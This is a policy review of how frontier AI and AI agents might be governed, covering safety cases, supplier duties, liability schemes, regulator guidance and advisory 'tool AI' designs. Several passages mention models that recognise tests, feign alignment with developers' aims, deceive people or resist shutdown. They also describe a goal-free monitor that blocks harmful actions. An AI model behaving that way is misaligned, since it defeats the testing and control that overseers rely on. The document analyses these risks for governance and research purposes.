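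AI companies have adopted safety cases for frontier AI, where the claim is typically that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, welcome the interest but think the AI researchers have left out much of the method.

They object mainly that these cases concentrate on the moment of release. Developers test a finished model, fail to find dangerous behaviour, and conclude that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers rely on decisions they made throughout the design as well as on tests. A frontier safety case should likewise cover the choice of training data, the training methods, the release and the monitoring afterwards.

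Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This omission is serious because a model's failure to carry out an attack in a test might mean that it can't, that the testers asked in the wrong way, or that it recognised the test.

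Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects on more basic grounds. He thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to defend the conclusion "this is safe" will look for support for it. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that only confirms what its writers had already decided. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development. This answers Greenblatt's objection only if someone independent can reject the case.

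The paper's own example shows that safety cases for frontier AI are far from ready. It sets out an argument that a frontier system will not lead to catastrophe, covering two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. But much of the evidence consists of placeholders, such as an "X%" reduction in harmful answers. The paper also acknowledges that it is unclear which dangers a frontier safety case should cover.

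Numbers may be hard to supply. Adler and Klaes report that the strictest level of a common safety standard allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 uses, while models for common classification tasks were wrong between once in ten and once in 1,000. Models have improved since 2022, but this gap helps explain why the refund case relies on caps and checks around the model. Nobody can design such caps and checks for a frontier model before knowing what its customers will connect it to.

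### Duties for suppliers

The shop's agent might depend on a model from one company, software from a second and computers from a third. According to Reed and colleagues, the business at the end of such a chain may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because a supplier is unaware of it, or because it arises only when the parts work together. The regulator usually holds that business responsible anyway. Reed and colleagues would keep the business primarily responsible but regulate suppliers too.

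One option is to impose requirements through contracts. British financial firms that outsource important functions must already ensure that the provider reports developments that could affect its work, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. This has led IT companies to offer special terms to financial firms. A similar rule for agents could require suppliers to disclose known faults and announce model changes. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small shop can only accept the supplier's standard contract or go elsewhere. Reed and colleagues also expect suppliers to resist making promises about agents because the agents' behaviour is so hard to predict.

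The other option is to regulate suppliers directly. Since 2025 the UK Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system. Designated companies must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with disruption and take part in incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the few large AI model developers to become candidates for designation once financial firms depend on them. The rules would not cover a supplier whose failure harmed many customers without threatening the financial system. Foreign governments may also object to British rules for their companies.

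Reed and colleagues also propose judging the system's actions by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Courts could apply this standard with help from people who know the job. Comparing only error rates would be misleading because the system works so much faster than a human, so the comparison should also include how much harm each could do before somebody stopped it.

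Finally, they want regulators to oversee systems while they run, with live access to logs and possibly the power to suspend a system. This would address both understanding and control, and could reveal a fault that affects a hundred firms using the same model. But regulators would need scarce skills, and a mistaken suspension could stop all of those firms at once.

Microsoft, which sells cloud services and AI, funded the research, although Reed and colleagues take responsibility for their views. Some of their proposals would give companies like Microsoft new duties, but others would suit these companies, including the suggestion that major AI providers might analyse risks to the whole system because regulators lack the expertise. A provider has a conflict of interest in judging whether its own product is causing the risk.

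### Can an organisation blame the machine?

Reed and colleagues write that, in the Dutch benefits scandal, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, and the data protection authority rejected the argument. They cite the data protection authority's advice on later legislation to compensate the victims, which is an unlikely source for such a ruling.

In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully keeping and using data on the nationality of childcare benefit applicants, including as an indicator in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky. The tax authority had chosen to use nationality in this way. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") dealt largely with harsh rules and how people applied them, and criticised ministers, parliament and the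 courts as well as the tax authority.

The Dutch case is therefore good evidence that an organisation answers for the systems it uses, but weak evidence that a regulator has considered and rejected a defence based on autonomy. The GDPR provides a stronger argument against that defence. Whoever decides why and how to process personal data must be able to show that the processing is lawful, and, as Reed and colleagues argue, deciding to use an agent is itself a decision about how to process data. The shop remains responsible even if it leaves the later decisions to the agent.

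Contract law may allow an exception. Under a United Nations model law that Reed and colleagues cite, a business is bound by what its automated system agrees to, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. A customer with a broken kettle could probably rely on an agent's promise of a €40 refund, but not one of €40,000.

### Liability and certification

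In 2016, Scherer proposed making companies liable for harm their AI systems cause, but reducing that liability for systems that a new agency had tested and certified as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems under different liability rules.

Suppose a refund agent reveals a customer's purchases to her employer and she loses €20,000 in earnings. If the agent is certified, she has to prove that somebody was negligent, for example that the shop ignored an alert. If she wins but all the companies involved are insolvent, she can claim from a public fund. If the agent is uncertified, she can claim the full €20,000 from the shop, its supplier or the model's developer without proving negligence. Whichever company pays then has to recover the others' shares from them.

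The second rule spares her from investigating a chain of companies, and it gives the shop a reason to ask hard questions before using an uncertified agent. It works by making poor assurance expensive and does not itself make the agent easier to understand or stop. It therefore depends on victims suing and defendants being able to pay. Hardly anyone will sue over a €40 refund, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Scherer accepts that catastrophic risks might require something stricter, such as approval before sale, which the United States requires for drugs. He presents the whole scheme as the start of a discussion.

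Today's agents would be harder to certify than the systems of 2016. A certificate covers a particular version, and Scherer expected courts to hold hearings on when a product had departed from that version. An agent that keeps notes on past cases may depart from it a little every day. His proposal on testing is still relevant. Developers would be exempt from strict liability during tests only if they followed the agency's rules, which he suggested might forbid tests on networked computers. AISI's test on the open internet in July 2026 would have broken such a rule.

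*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that the human approvers who take the blame for a system can also shield the company from legal liability. Contracts that limit a supplier's liability make things harder still for the victim. Tschider would shift liability to the people "outside the loop" who design, test and manage the system. They can usually do more to prevent the next accident than an employee who has two seconds for each request.

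### What regulators have said so far

Official guidance on agents has mostly explained existing duties. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The government launched it in January 2026 and called it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA issued a revised version in May after more than 60 companies had commented. Frequent revision suits a fast-changing technology. The case studies, however, describe what companies say they do and contain little evidence of how well it works. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that data protection authorities in France, Spain and the UK have also commented on agents.

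The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change banking, insurance and other services for consumers. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, dated July 6, 2026, concludes that the existing framework is sound, including the rules that make named senior managers accountable for their part of a firm. No firm asked to change that model. The model has the advantage of placing responsibility on people who can decide whether to use an agent, though they may understand the agent no better than the staff who watch it.

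Mills makes seven recommendations. Among other things, the FCA should review which activities it regulates, monitor the move to more autonomous systems, and use AI to look for problems across firms. The last would help it find risks that no single firm can see, because many firms may depend on the same model. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to finish reviewing its remit within three to six months and to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

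Mills describes growing autonomy through the same five named human roles as Feng and colleagues, but defines "consultant" differently. For Feng and colleagues, the agent leads the work and the human advises it, while for Mills, the AI advises and the human decides. A rule for "consultant-level" systems would therefore cover an agent that leads the work under one scheme and an advisory system under the other, so lawmakers should describe the role in full.

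### Keeping AI advisory

The most radical requirement would be that AI not act at all. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that people worried about dangerous AI had overlooked a safer design, the "tool AI". It would work out which action best served a goal and show the result to a person, who could ignore it, just as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car.

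Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would not stay tools. His economic argument is that a person who has to read and carry out every suggestion slows the system down, so a competitor who removes that person gains an advantage. He also argued that acting makes a system more capable, since it can choose which information to gather, which calculations to run and which experiments to try.

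Events have mostly proved him right. Mills observes that financial firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and Anthropic has made automated checks the default in its coding agent. But this does not show that a legal restriction would fail, since competition also gives firms a reason to skip safety tests, and the law makes them test anyway. A restriction would be hard to enforce, however, because any customer with some programming skill can connect an advisory model to tools.

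More recent proposals go beyond asking developers to leave out the last step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and answer questions with estimates of its uncertainty, but would be trained to have no goals of its own. Bengio and his colleagues worry that a highly capable system with goals might deceive people or resist being switched off, and that even a system that only gives advice could manipulate the people it advises if it had hidden goals. It is still unclear whether anyone can build a Scientist AI that competes with today's agents.

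One proposed use of the Scientist AI is to estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. The Scientist AI has no goals here, but the combined system still acts without a human. "Non-agentic" and "advisory" are therefore different requirements, and a law that required one would not necessarily ensure the other.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face take a narrower position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. They object to agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, but accept agents over which people keep some control. To show why human checks can matter, they cite a 1980 incident in which American warning systems falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people averted disaster by comparing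 the warning with other sources.

Speed also has benefits. Mills reports that people in the UK keep £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest. Many could earn more by switching, but advice helps only those who follow it. An agent that moved the money could also help those who don't, and each extra percentage point of interest on the full sum would earn savers £3 billion a year. But Mills also warns that money could move continuously if enough people delegated their finances to agents.

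It seems more sensible to decide this task by task than for AI as a whole. Some businesses already do. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft reports on where customers' wealth comes from, but people validate and approve the reports, and the agents do not decide whether to accept a customer. Dayos uses an agent for password resets but not for security changes. Both companies give up speed where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. The refund shop could do the same by letting its agent pay small refunds and only advise on large ones.
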